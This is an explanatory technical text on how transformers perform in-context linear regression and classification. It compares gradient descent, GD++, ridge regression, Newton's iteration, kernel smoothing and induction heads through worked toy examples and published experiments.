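When inputs vary more in some directions than in others, a plain gradient step gives distorted weights. If the inputs have covariance matrix C, a step of size one on a long prompt gives roughly Cw*, as noted earlier, instead of the true weights w*. A preconditioner is a matrix that multiplies the gradient to reduce this distortion. Zhang and colleagues showed that a layer trained on prompts with n examples predicts

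ŷ = xᵀΓ⁻¹ · (1/m) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, where Γ = (1 + 1/n)C + (tr(C)/n) I

Here m is the number of examples in the new prompt, and tr(C) is the sum of the variances of the input's entries. The matrix Γ⁻¹ is the preconditioner. Training sets it, and the layer uses the same matrix for every later prompt.

In the simplest case, the d entries of each input are independent and have variance 1, so C = I. Then Γ is (1 + (d + 1)/n) times the identity matrix, and the preconditioner just sets the step size to n/(n + d + 1). With 10 examples in 10 dimensions, the step size is 10/21, or about 0.48. With 100 examples, it is 0.90. A short prompt contains chance correlations between the entries of its inputs, and a smaller step reduces the error they cause.

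Suppose the inputs have two entries with variances 4 and 1. A plain step of size one gives weights of (4w₁, w₂) on average, and no single learning rate can recover both w₁ and w₂. For n = 10, Γ has 4.9 and 1.6 on its diagonal, so the preconditioned step gives (0.82w₁, 0.63w₂). As n grows, Γ⁻¹ approaches C⁻¹ and the average weights approach (w₁, w₂). For finite n, the weights shrink most in the direction with the least variance, as in ridge regression. Ahn and colleagues similarly describe the term with tr(C) as a regulariser that matters most when examples are few and the inputs vary widely.

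The exact preconditioner also depends on the rules used in training. When Mahankali and colleagues used smaller hidden weights in the directions where the inputs vary most, the best preconditioner was a multiple of C⁻¹, with no added term.

The learned preconditioner, which acts as a step size in the primal form, changes the kernel in the dual form. The layer computes the similarity of two inputs as xᵢᵀΓ⁻¹x instead of xᵢ·x, which gives less weight to directions in which all inputs vary a lot.

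Because training fixes Γ, the layer can't adjust it to a new prompt. A layer trained on prompts of 10 examples in 10 dimensions always multiplies by 10/21. On a prompt with millions of examples, its prediction approaches 10/21 of the right answer. Zhang and colleagues found that the extra error falls roughly as 1/m and 1/n², where m is the length of the new prompt and n is the length of the training prompts, so longer test prompts can't make up for short training prompts.

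The fixed matrix is also why the layer fails when the input covariance changes. If we multiply every input by c, the covariance becomes c²C, but the preconditioner still corrects for C. The prediction is then about c² times the right answer, so tripling the inputs makes it about nine times the right answer. Least squares would still give the right answer because it computes the correction from the prompt. Changing how the labels are generated does much less harm. With long prompts, the layer comes close to the best linear predictor even if the labels are noisy or depend nonlinearly on the inputs.

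Zhang and colleagues proved that varied training doesn't solve this for a single linear layer. They gave each prompt its own variances, drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1. Training again reached the best possible weights, but the layer had to use the same matrix for every prompt. With very long prompts, the prediction averaged one third of the right answer, because prompts with large variances have the most influence on the loss and lead to a small step size. The larger softmax transformers in their 2023 experiments gained more from varied training, but still did worse than least squares when the researchers multiplied the variances by nine.

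### Softmax heads

Von Oswald and colleagues found that one trained softmax head couldn't reach the loss of a gradient step, and adjusting the training settings made no significant difference. Two heads came much closer in both loss and implicit weights, but they still didn't match gradient descent as precisely as linear attention did.

The improvement came from the cancellation described earlier, in which one head subtracts the constant part of the other's softmax weights. The trained weights showed this pattern. After each key-query matrix was scaled by its head's output, the unwanted entries in the two matrices were almost exactly opposite, and the sum of the scaled matrices was close to the diagonal matrix of the construction.

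*In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) extends this result to layers with many softmax heads. The trained models have positive, negative, and dummy heads. The positive and negative heads together approximate a "debiased" gradient step, which subtracts the prompt's average input from each input. This subtraction arises because softmax divides the weights to make them sum to one, so they can only reflect how far each score is from the average score.

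The debiased and plain steps can differ greatly in a short prompt. In the toy problem, subtracting the average from the scores 1 and 3 gives −1 and 1, so the debiased step with η = 1 predicts ½(−2 + 3) = 0.5, while the plain step predicts 5.5. The paper proves that when the examples far outnumber the dimensions, the two steps coincide and the softmax layer learns the same algorithm as linear attention.

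In the same analysis, a layer with only one head acts as a nonparametric predictor, a class that includes kernel smoothing, and its error falls more slowly as examples are added to the prompt. Adding a second head can therefore change which description fits the layer best.

### Classification

In regression, the softmax division gets in the way of an exact gradient step. Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, found a classification problem where the division is part of the algorithm. Each label is +1 or −1, and the small model predicts the sign of w·x. Write zᵢ for yᵢxᵢ, so that w·zᵢ is positive when w classifies example i correctly. Zhang and Cao use the exponential loss, which theorists often group with the loss of logistic regression:

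L(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ exp(−w·zᵢ)

Its gradient is −(1/n) Σᵢ exp(−w·zᵢ)zᵢ. Dividing the gradient by the loss cancels the 1/n and turns the exponentials into softmax weights:

w ← w − α∇L(w)/L(w) = w + α Σᵢ sᵢzᵢ, where sᵢ = exp(−w·zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−w·zⱼ)

This is one step of normalised gradient descent, and the sum on the right is exactly the output of a single softmax head with w (up to sign) as the query and the zᵢ as keys and values. For example, if w = (1, 0), z₁ = (1, 0) and z₂ = (0, 1), the softmax weights are 0.27 and 0.73, and a step with α = 1 gives w = (1.27, 0.73). The second example gets more weight because w · z₂ = 0, so the current w does not classify it either way.

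Zhang and Cao also proved that training leads to this layer. They trained a softmax layer to reproduce the result of one plain gradient step, without dividing by the loss, but it learned the normalised step instead. They take this as a sign that transformers may learn algorithms different from the ones used to supervise them. This interpretation seems generous, because their analysis shows that training from zero weights adjusts only two numbers, the step size and the scale of the inputs, and leaves the softmax division in place. With many examples in many dimensions, the loss is also nearly the same for every prompt, so dividing by it has almost the same effect as choosing a different learning rate.

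The setting is also easier than ordinary in-context learning. The prompt contains a separate token for w, the layer outputs new weights instead of a label, and the training targets are gradient steps. The theorem shows that softmax attention can learn an exact optimisation step when trained to imitate one, but it doesn't show that training it to predict labels would lead to the same result.

### Inputs and labels in separate tokens

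All the regression results above assume that each token contains both an input and its label. In a language model's prompt, the two are usually in different tokens. A layer that takes the gradient step needs to multiply each label by its input, so the model must first bring each pair together in one token.

Proposition 3 of von Oswald and colleagues shows that one attention layer can turn separate input and label tokens into the equivalent of Proposition 1's combined tokens. Each token contains a code for its position in the prompt. The layer's matrices make the query of each input token match the key of the next position, so the layer copies the label that follows into the input token, overwriting its position code.

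To see whether training finds this arrangement, the researchers trained a two-layer model on prompts in which inputs and labels alternated. Its loss matched that of one gradient step. Training took about ten times as long as with combined tokens, and its speed varied widely between random seeds. Shortly before the loss fell, the first layer's output for each token began to depend strongly on the next token but not on the others. This suggests that the first layer learned to copy the labels and the second then took the gradient step, so the number of layers in a transformer doesn't reliably indicate how many gradient steps it takes.

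Attempts to train this model with linear attention in both layers failed, so the first layer had to use softmax. Softmax can put nearly all of its weight on one token, so it is well suited to copying.

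## With more layers, is it gradient descent, ridge regression or a faster method?

In the toy problem (1, 0) → 2, (1, 1) → 3, (1, 2) →, the hand-built layer predicted 5.5 and replaced the labels with the errors −0.5 and −1. A second layer with the same matrices computes the same scores, 1 and 3, because the inputs have not changed, but it multiplies them by the errors. The correction is ½[1 × (−0.5) + 3 × (−1)] = −1.75, so the prediction falls to 3.75. In the primal form, this step changes the implicit weights from (2.5, 1.5) to (1.75, 1). The next three steps predict 4.25, 4.06 and 4.09. The predictions converge to 4 as the weights converge to (2, 1), which fits both examples exactly.

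The dual coefficients, which were (1, 1.5) after one step and (0.75, 1) after two, converge to (1, 1), and the prediction is still a kernel sum. To see whether von Oswald and colleagues were right to limit the kernel smoothing view to a single layer, we can write each prediction as a weighted sum of the original labels:

| Gradient steps | Weight on the first label (2) | Weight on the second label (3) | Prediction |
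|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| Many | −1 | 2 | 4 |

The first example's score against the test input is 1 in every row, but the second example causes its weight to drop to zero and then turn negative. If the first example were alone in the prompt, many steps would give its label a weight of 1. An average with positive weights can't produce this change, so von Oswald and colleagues are right about kernel smoothing.

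Kernel regression still holds as a description, though, in the wider sense of a fitted kernel sum. Their own result for deeper models is an example. If the first feed-forward part turns the inputs into features and the later attention layers take gradient steps, the model approaches the least-squares fit for the kernel those features define.

### Gradient descent on transformed inputs

Plain gradient descent is slow when the inputs extend further in some directions than in others. The eigenvalues of the matrix S = Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ measure this extent along the main directions. In the toy problem they are 2.62 and 0.38, and their ratio, the condition number κ, is 6.9. A step size that suits the first direction is too small for the second, and even the best fixed step size removes only about 25% of the remaining error in the weights at each step.

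In their 2023 experiments, von Oswald and colleagues found that trained models with several linear attention layers do better than this. They first trained a model that applies one layer twice, and it beat two steps of gradient descent. Early in training its predictions resembled those of plain gradient descent, but by the end they matched a variant that the researchers called GD++. Each GD++ layer takes a gradient step on the labels and also changes every input, including the test input:

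x ← (I − γS)x

In the paper, S is XXᵀ, where the columns of X are the inputs. One attention head can make both changes. Its value matrix now keeps the inputs as well as computing the errors, and its projection matrix multiplies the input part by −γ.

The transformation shrinks the long directions more than the short ones. An eigenvalue λ of S becomes λ(1 − γλ)², so with γ = 0.2 the toy problem's eigenvalues become 0.59 and 0.33. The condition number falls from 6.9 to 1.8, so a well-chosen step now removes about 71% of the remaining error. The next layer computes its scores from the transformed inputs, so in the dual form GD++ uses a different kernel in each layer, and each kernel depends on the whole prompt. The preconditioner of a single trained layer can't depend on the prompt, because training fixed it in advance.

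In the looped two-layer models, training reached a smaller γ for longer prompts, 0.179 with 10 examples and 0.029 with 100. This makes sense because S has larger eigenvalues for longer prompts, so a large γ would overshoot. With 25 examples, the eigenvalues of S ranged from 0.097 to 7.7 across 10,000 problems, a ratio of about 80. By the paper's formula, the trained value γ = 0.099 reduces that ratio to about 16.

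For the looped models, the weights are part of the evidence for GD++. Von Oswald and colleagues could average the trained matrices with constructed ones without harming performance, as in the single-layer case. They then trained a model with five separate layers, which reached a loss close to zero. Five steps of GD++ matched its predictions almost perfectly after the researchers tuned ten numbers, a learning rate and a γ for each step. But averaging this model's weights with constructed ones raised the loss, except with some random seeds, so the evidence that it implements GD++ rests on its predictions. The researchers suspected that their correction for scale was too simple for separate layers.

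The evidence from tests on unfamiliar inputs is also weaker for deep models. The five-layer model and GD++ agreed less well far from the training range. The researchers had also limited all token values to between −10 and 10 to keep training stable, which caps the loss of both methods on extreme inputs and makes them look more alike there.

### What deep softmax models predict

Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, trained standard transformers with softmax attention and feed-forward blocks on noiseless prompts of 40 pairs, with 8 entries per input. Their best model had 16 layers. They compared its predictions with those of several textbook methods. They also estimated its implicit weights by fitting a linear function to its predictions on many test inputs with the same prompt.

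The model's predictions and weights closely matched those of least squares, with normalised squared differences below 0.01 for almost any number of examples. A single gradient step and a single pass through the examples one at a time matched the model less closely. Nearest-neighbour methods, which average the labels of the three closest examples, matched it especially poorly.

With fewer than 8 examples, many weight vectors fit the prompt perfectly, and the model's predictions matched those of the shortest one. Akyürek and colleagues had drawn the hidden weights from a normal distribution centred on zero, so they suggest that the model had learned to guess well under uncertainty. To check this, they added noise to the labels. If the noise has variance σ² and the hidden weights have variance τ², the best possible predictor is ridge regression with λ = σ²/τ². For every combination of variances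 they tried, this λ also gave the best fit to the model's behaviour.

So whether the model's predictions match least squares or ridge regression depends largely on the training data. Without noise, the best ridge penalty is zero and the two methods are the same. We can learn little from this match about how the model computes its predictions, because any model close to the lowest possible training loss must predict nearly the same values as the best predictor, whether it uses gradient steps, matrix inversion or another method. Akyürek and colleagues acknowledge that their comparisons don't identify the internal procedure, and they also trained probes to look for the least-squares weights in the model's internal states.

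Smaller models show more about which algorithm a model resembles because they can't reach the best predictor. One-layer models were closest to a single gradient step, models with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and models with eight or more were closest to least squares. The paper calls these changes with depth algorithmic phase transitions, but adds that the one-layer models were "not well-approximated in an absolute sense" by a gradient step.

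The ridge phase is puzzling because the labels in this experiment had no noise, so there was nothing to gain from a penalty. The medium-sized models may have been running an iterative method that they had too few layers to finish. Such a method first recovers the weights in the directions where the inputs extend furthest, which is also where ridge regression shrinks them least. In the toy problem, two gradient steps with η = 0.5 recover 88% of the right weights along the long direction and 18% along the short one. Ridge regression with λ = 1 recovers 72% and 28%. If this explanation is right, the models need not change algorithm as they get deeper.

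### Building ridge regression out of layers

The obstacle to computing ridge regression directly in a transformer is the matrix inverse in (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy. Attention and feed-forward layers multiply and add easily, but inversion requires division. Akyürek and colleagues proved that one transformer layer can perform any of four basic operations: copying numbers between tokens, multiplying small matrices, dividing by a number, and taking weighted sums. They built learning algorithms from these operations.

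Their ridge construction uses the Sherman–Morrison formula of 1950, which updates an inverse when one example is added:

(A + xxᵀ)⁻¹ = A⁻¹ − A⁻¹xxᵀA⁻¹ / (1 + xᵀA⁻¹x)

The only division is by an ordinary number. For the toy problem with λ = 1, the inverse starts as the identity matrix. The first example changes its top-left entry to 0.5, and the second changes its rows to (0.4, −0.2) and (−0.2, 0.6). Multiplying this matrix by Xᵀy = (5, 3) gives the weights (1.4, 0.8) and the prediction 3.0, the same as ridge regression.

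The theorem covers one such update, which takes a constant number of layers, and the paper proposes stacking groups of layers to handle more examples. The trained model is unlikely to work this way, because it had 16 layers and handling 40 examples one after another would take at least 40. The construction also stores a d × d matrix in a token. For 8-dimensional problems that matrix has 64 entries, but Akyürek and colleagues found ridge-like behaviour in models with only 16 numbers per token.

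*Transformers as Statisticians* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) avoids the inverse by building ridge regression from gradient steps on the penalised loss, with one attention layer per step and at most three heads in each layer. Its theorem guarantees an error of at most ε with a number of layers proportional to κ log(1/ε), where κ is the condition number after adding the penalty. To reduce the error to 1% of its largest possible starting value, the formula gives 94 layers for κ = 10 and 923 for κ = 100. Fewer layers may be enough, but these figures show how many plain gradient steps a badly conditioned problem can require. A larger penalty reduces the number by bringing the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue closer to 1.

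A transformer can also adapt the penalty to the prompt. Bai and colleagues trained one model on problems with two noise levels, 0.1 and 0.5, without telling it which applied. With 20 examples, its error approached the best possible value at both levels, and it did better than ridge regression with any single penalty λ. They proved that a transformer could do this by running several ridge regressions in parallel, testing them on held-out examples, and using the one with the smallest error. We can't tell from the errors whether the trained model did this, but ridge regression with one fixed penalty is too simple a description of its predictions.

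### Newton's iteration

A matrix inverse can also come from repeated multiplication, and much faster than by gradient descent. To invert a number s without dividing, we can start with a guess m and repeatedly replace it with 2m − sm². The product sm should end up equal to 1, and each iteration squares its distance from 1:

1 − s(2m − sm²) = (1 − sm)²

If the distance starts at 0.5, it falls to 0.25, then 0.0625, then about 0.004. Gradient descent multiplies the distance by the same factor each time, so with a factor of 0.5 it falls from 0.5 to 0.25, then 0.125, then 0.0625.

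Günther Schulz published the version for matrices in 1933. It replaces M with 2M − MSM, so that M approaches the inverse of S, and the weights after each iteration are MXᵀy. We can start the toy problem from M = ½I, which gives the same weights as one gradient step with η = 1. From there, each Newton iteration doubles the number of gradient steps that would produce the same weights:

| Newton iterations | Equivalent gradient steps | Prediction |
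|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 3.75 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.063 |
| 3 | 8 | 4.043 |
| 4 | 16 | 4.008 |
| 5 | 32 | 4.0003 |

A gradient step multiplies the remaining error by I − ½S. A Newton iteration squares the accumulated factor, which doubles the number of gradient steps it represents. The number of gradient steps needed for an error ε therefore grows with κ log(1/ε), while the number of Newton iterations grows only with log κ + log log(1/ε). Newton's iteration is a second-order method, meaning it uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. For squared error, S determines the curvature.

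Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, showed that attention is well suited to this calculation. In their construction, each token contains its input x and the product Mx, rather than the matrix M itself. With Mx as the query, the inputs xᵢ as keys and the vectors Mxᵢ as values, the attention sum is Σᵢ Mxᵢ(xᵢ·Mx) = MSMx. The layer subtracts this from 2Mx to complete one iteration. A transformer with k + 8 layers can perform k iterations, with three layers for setup and five for reading out the prediction. An earlier construction needed thirteen layers per iteration, as *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (2024) notes.

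Newton's iteration also has a dual form. Its weights are sums of terms SʲXᵀy, and each of these is a weighted sum of the example inputs, so the prediction is again a kernel sum. The same holds for GD++ and ridge regression. If we knew which of these methods a model uses, we would know how it finds the coefficients of the kernel sum, but not whether the retrieval description or the learning description is correct.

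### Comparing layers with iterations

Fu and colleagues trained a 12-layer softmax transformer with the settings Garg and colleagues used. They then froze it and trained a separate linear readout for each layer to see what the model could predict at that depth. The predictions improved steadily from layer to layer. To compare a layer with an algorithm, they measured the cosine similarity between the two sets of errors and picked the number of algorithm iterations that gave the best match.

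From layer 3 to layer 9, each layer corresponded to about three more iterations of Newton's method. The number of gradient descent steps needed to match a layer grew exponentially with depth, and some layers each made as much progress as hundreds of steps. The last few layers had essentially reached the least-squares answer.

The team also trained a model on badly conditioned inputs, with κ = 100. The directions of high and low variance differed from prompt to prompt, so no fixed preconditioner could correct for them. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps to converge, but the transformer's final layers still matched 21 Newton iterations, as on well-conditioned inputs. This is strong evidence against the view that each layer takes one plain gradient step, and it means that the model must compute its correction for curvature from the prompt.

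Fu and colleagues also trained a ten-layer LSTM, an older network that reads its input in order and keeps a limited memory. A readout from its first layer did as well as one from its last, which suggests that retraining the readouts doesn't explain the transformer's steady improvement across layers. The LSTM's errors were most similar to those of gradient descent on one example at a time, scoring 0.954 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The transformer scored 0.806 against that method.

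The case for Newton's method in particular is much weaker. The transformer's errors were more similar to those of Newton's method (0.991) than to those of ordinary gradient descent (0.957), but BFGS, which estimates the curvature from successive gradients, also kept pace with the layers. Fu and colleagues therefore claim only that the model approximates some second-order method.

Their construction doesn't fit the trained model well either. With 12 layers it performs only four Newton iterations, far fewer than 21, and it uses a simpler attention function than softmax. Linear attention alone also can't easily account for three iterations per layer. A linear attention layer multiplies three token representations together, so it can at most triple the highest power of the inputs, while three Newton iterations raise that power about eightfold. Softmax and feed-forward parts can do more, but nobody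 has shown how the trained model uses them to make this progress.

### Can error curves identify an algorithm?

The doubling in the toy problem makes layer-by-layer comparisons hard to interpret. Newton's method after k iterations makes the same prediction there as gradient descent after 2ᵏ steps, so a layer that matches one also matches the other. Fu and colleagues start their Newton iteration from a multiple of S, so their two sequences don't coincide exactly, but each Newton iteration still squares the error. Their linear trend for Newton's method and exponential trend for gradient descent therefore largely reflect the same thing, which is how much progress the model makes per layer.

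Even the rate of progress doesn't distinguish the two leading candidates. Vladymyrov, von Oswald and colleagues proved in *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (2024) that GD++, with suitable settings, needs only about log κ + log log(1/ε) steps, the same rate as Newton's method. Each layer of GD++ improves the conditioning for the next, so later steps are much more effective. Fu and colleagues count this as support for their view, since GD++ is second-order. It also supports von Oswald and colleagues, who had described the models as correcting for curvature. The two groups now disagree mainly about whether to call such a method a form of gradient descent.

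A sharper test is to change the labels and leave the inputs alone, which should make no difference to how the proposed algorithm works. Larger inputs would be a worse test, because an iterative method with a step size fixed by training would fail on them too. Gradient descent from zero, GD++, Newton's method and ridge regression with a fixed penalty all multiply Xᵀy by a matrix computed from the inputs. If the labels triple, the methods' predictions triple, and their squared errors become nine times as large.

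Garg and colleagues' 2022 model already failed this test slightly. Its error on tripled hidden weights was 0.028, whereas a ninefold increase would have given about 0.005. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) ran a more direct version. The researchers trained a 12-layer transformer on problems with 20 examples and 5 entries per input, then changed the distribution of the labels but kept the eigenvalues of the input matrices the same. Gradient descent would have been equally reliable on the new problems, but the transformer became much less accurate. A different type of network, built from gated convolutions and applied repeatedly, had an error 10,000 times smaller on the new labels. The paper takes the transformer's failure as a sign that it was not running a standard numerical algorithm. The failure counts against exact versions of Newton's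 method and ridge regression as much as against gradient descent.

Naim (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, found the same kind of failure in noiseless polynomial regression, where the prompt contained enough information to determine the rule. Models that were nearly perfect on familiar problems did much worse when either the inputs or the rules came from a different distribution. Naim traced the failures to the architecture. The final normalisation step limits how large the output can be, so predictions level off at that limit. Attention also concentrates on a few of the context examples, which can leave the others with little influence.

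If only the final step fails, the earlier layers could still have found the right weights, even though the model can't output a large answer. But if the model ignores most of the examples, it isn't running least squares or any method that converges to it. A failure on new labels therefore shows that the model as a whole doesn't implement an exact algorithm, but we need to look inside the model to see which part departs from one.

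Most constructions rely on gradient descent, according to *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026), because attention multiplies easily and gradient descent replaces division with repeated multiplication and addition. A related paper, *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026), built a small transformer that computes the least-squares formula directly and divides using layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales each token. When the researchers trained transformers of the same size several times, the models reached low errors, but in one run the second layer's normalisation did not seem to perform the division as it did in the construction. Two training runs can apparently reach similar errors in different ways, even with the same task and architecture.

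## When is attention better described as averaging over similar examples?

In linear regression, a model often has to predict a value outside the range of the labels in its prompt. With 10 context examples and a test input from the same distribution, each of the 11 labels is equally likely to be the largest or the smallest, so the test label falls outside the range of the other 10 with probability 2/11, or about 18%. A model that only averages the context labels must get all of these cases wrong.

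### The range test

In the toy problem (1, 0) → 2, (1, 1) → 3, (1, 2) → ?, the right answer is 4, but a softmax head that averages the labels predicts 2.88. The head turns the scores 1 and 3 into weights of about 0.12 and 0.88, the same weights as kernel smoothing with the exponential kernel k(x, x′) = exp(x·x′).

The exponential kernel doesn't measure closeness alone. We can split it into three factors:

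exp(x·x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2) × exp(‖x‖²/2) × exp(‖x′‖²/2)

The first factor is a Gaussian kernel with σ = 1. The second depends only on the test input and cancels in the division, but the third gives more weight to example inputs with larger norms. With the Gaussian kernel alone, the weights would be 0.18 and 0.82 and the prediction 2.82.

Training can change the kernel through the key and query matrices. Tripling the scores puts nearly all the weight on the second example and gives a prediction of 2.998, while setting them to zero gives the plain average, 2.5. No choice of these matrices can raise the prediction above 3, the largest label. The value matrix could multiply every label by 1.39, which would produce 4 here, but the same head would then predict 3.47 for the test input (1, 0), whose label is 2.

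We can use this limit to distinguish label averaging from regression. If the prompt's rule puts the correct answer outside the range of the example labels, a prediction beyond that range rules out label averaging. A prediction inside the range is consistent with either method, since ridge regression with λ = 1 also stays within it, at 3.0, in the toy problem. The transformer that Garg and colleagues trained in 2022 must sometimes predict beyond the range, because about 5% of test labels lie outside it with 40 examples, and the model's average error of 0.0006 is too small for it to have missed them.

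A model can predict values outside the range of the context labels even if all its heads only average, because later layers can average something other than the labels. Suppose the first softmax layer also computes an average for each context example and subtracts it from that example's label. The averages are 2.5 and 2.73, so the labels 2 and 3 become errors of −0.5 and 0.27. A second layer with the same attention weights averages these errors for the test input and adds the result, 0.18, to the first prediction, for a total of 3.06. This prediction weights the original labels by −0.06 and 1.06, so it is no longer an average of them. With many such layers, it approaches 3.65.

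### Gradient descent on a function

Correcting errors in this way is close to functional gradient descent, which changes a whole function f instead of a list of weights. Starting from f = 0, each step is

f ← f − η Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) k(xᵢ, ·)

where the dot stands for whatever input we later give to f. Each example pushes the function up or down around its own input, in proportion to the current miss, and the kernel determines how far the push spreads. With the dot product as kernel, this is ordinary gradient descent on a linear rule.

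*Transformers Implement Functional Gradient Descent to Learn Non-Linear Functions In Context* (2023) gives simple values for a transformer's matrices that make it carry out these steps, and reports evidence that training leads to those values. The nonlinearity inside attention determines the kernel. The steps converge to the best possible predictor if that kernel matches the distribution of the rules.

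The toy problem shows why the match matters. After many steps, the function fits both labels exactly with either kernel, but it predicts 5.72 for the test input with the undivided exponential kernel and 4 with the dot product. Two examples aren't enough to determine which prediction is better. That depends on what kinds of rules usually produce such examples, and the model can only have learned that in training.

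On this account, retrieval and learning are parts of one procedure. The kernel determines which examples count as similar, and the gradient steps set how much each contributes. Softmax attention fits the account only approximately. A gradient step needs a symmetric kernel, but softmax divides by a different total for each input, which can make the weights asymmetric. In the two-layer calculation above, the second example has a weight of 0.5 in the first example's average, but the first has a weight of only 0.27 in the second's.

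### Long prompts and narrow kernels

Adding examples turns an average into a fit only if the kernel also narrows. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What and How does In-Context Learning Learn?*, claim a closer match between softmax attention and a fit. They study examples whose values are a random linear function of kernel features, plus noise, so the best possible prediction is kernel ridge regression. They write that predictor as a variant of attention, with the matrix inverse (K + λI)⁻¹ in place of the softmax division. Their Proposition 4.3 states that ordinary softmax attention equals this variant, up to a constant factor, in the limit of an infinitely long prompt. The proposition assumes a Gaussian kernel, independent examples, and queries, keys and values of length one.

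The constant can't be the same for every rule, though. Suppose the keys are spread evenly around a circle and each value is a point on another circle. If the value goes round once each time the key does, softmax attention on an infinitely long prompt returns a vector that points in the right direction but has only 0.45 times the right length. If the value goes round twice, the length falls to 0.11 times the right length. Kernel ridge regression recovers the full length in both cases. Attention with a fixed kernel averages over a neighbourhood of the test input, which blurs a rule that varies quickly, however many examples the prompt contains.

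Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning on Structured Manifolds*, analyse kernel smoothing with an adjustable bandwidth. They consider inputs that lie on a curved surface inside a larger space, as a sheet of paper can curl through a room. The rule only has to be smooth, in the sense that nearby points on the surface have similar labels. Their transformer reproduces Gaussian kernel smoothing exactly:

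1. The early layers create an extra token for each example and store in it the difference between the test input and the example's input.
2. They compute the squared distance from that difference, divide it by the squared bandwidth, and copy the label into the same token.
3. The last layer uses the negative scaled distances as its softmax scores and averages the labels.

Only the last layer averages labels. The earlier layers prepare the comparison and use ReLU attention instead of softmax, so the construction isn't a standard transformer.

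Shen and colleagues also bound the error of a trained model. One part of the bound shrinks as the number of training tasks grows. The other depends on the prompt length n and, up to logarithmic factors, falls as n^(−2α/(2α+d)), where d is the dimension of the surface and α measures how smooth the rule is. For α = 1, halving this part of the squared error takes four times as many examples on a two-dimensional surface and about 2,000 times as many on a 20-dimensional one. The dimension of the surrounding space doesn't affect this rate, and no method can do substantially better when the rule is known only to be smooth.

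By contrast, least squares finds a noiseless linear rule in 20 dimensions from 20 examples because it assumes the rule is linear. Averaging therefore works well when the rule is smooth but otherwise unknown and the examples lie close to the test input. Shen and colleagues found that, in models trained on smooth rules, the last layer's attention scores correlated strongly with a Gaussian kernel for prompts of 8, 16 and 32 examples. This correlation is more direct evidence of averaging than a match in errors, although the earlier layers could still be performing other computations.

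### Choosing between classes

When the labels are categories, the range test checks whether a model can produce a category that is missing from the prompt. An average of category labels is a weighted vote, so it can only produce a category that appears there. In Garg and colleagues' French-to-English example, the labels are "house" and "cat" and the correct answer is "dog", so a model that answers correctly must do more than average labels. The test can't distinguish averaging from other methods when every category appears in the prompt, as in most classification tasks.

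*Softmax ≥ Linear* studies a classification problem of this kind, in which each class has a hidden direction and every input belongs to the class whose direction is closest. After one kernel gradient step from zero on cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, the score for a class is η/n times the sum of k(xᵢ, x) over that class's examples. A final softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For inputs of length one, softmax attention computes the same scores with a Gaussian kernel, except that it divides them by the total over all classes.

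Kernel smoothing and the kernel gradient step always predict the same class, because dividing every score by the same positive number doesn't change which is largest. They differ only in their confidence, so accuracy can't distinguish the two descriptions here. If the toy problem's labels 2 and 3 name two classes, smoothing gives class 3 a vote of 0.88. The final softmax turns this into a probability of 0.68, or 0.98 if the layer first multiplies the votes by 5.

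The division in softmax attention acts as a learning rate that depends on the test input. The rate is lower when many examples lie close to the test input, so more nearby examples don't automatically make the prediction more confident. In this analysis, linear attention has one adjustable quantity, the learning rate, while softmax attention also has the width of its kernel. Trained layers of both kinds used the solutions that the theory predicts. The softmax layer did better on difficult versions of the task, and in the experiments this advantage came from both the shape of the kernel and the adaptive learning rate.

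Tabular models offer a practical test of whether averaging is enough. Miftachov and colleagues built a model whose last stage averages labels using a Gaussian kernel. On 55 two-class datasets, its mean accuracy was 82.87%, compared with 82.91% for a control that had the same extra training but kept an ordinary neural network as its last stage. Requiring the model to average labels at the end therefore lowered mean accuracy by only 0.04 percentage points.

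The kernel works this well only with the model's learned representations. On records of diabetes patients, a vote among the five nearest cases was right 68.8% of the time using distances between the raw measurements, and 75.3% using distances between the model's representations. The learned distance gave more weight to glucose and body mass index, which are established risk factors.

When a model ends with an explicit kernel, the weighted average over stored cases is less informative than it looks, because earlier layers have processed all the stored labels before the kernel compares any cases. The representations it compares can therefore depend on those labels. In principle, the earlier layers could fit a rule and place cases with the same predicted class close together, and the average would then repeat their decision. The kernel shows users which cases received weight, but those weights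 can still come from a fitted rule.

### Induction heads

The clearest case of lookup in a transformer is the induction head, which became prominent through *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). If a sequence contains the token A followed by B and later ends in A, an induction head makes B more likely as the next token. It works in two steps:

1. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token into the token after it, so B now carries a record that A came before it.
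2. The induction head uses the current A as its query, finds the token that carries a record of A, and copies that token, B, into its prediction.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains why an induction head needs more than one layer to continue the sequence A B … A with B. Until the first layer copies information about the first A to B's position, B and the second A have no information in common for attention to match. This mechanism doesn't require A and B to have appeared together in training, so it is useful for unfamiliar sequences.

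*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* makes the broader claim that these heads play a major role in in-context learning in large models. A later experiment supports part of this claim. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers replaced the output of every induction head with zeros. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights fell to chance on artificial token sequences, and a model with 3 billion weights became much worse. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference. This is causal evidence, but the task was to continue patterned sequences, where copying what came before is a large part of the solution, so the result doesn't show that induction heads can do regression.

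Exact matching is also a poor strategy when a long context rarely repeats. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026) show in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* that an induction head can instead average over partial matches. They train transformers on sequences where the last k tokens determine the next token's probabilities. In the simplest version of their construction, the head gives every earlier position the weight exp(β × number of matching tokens), where β sets how sharply the weight increases with each additional match.

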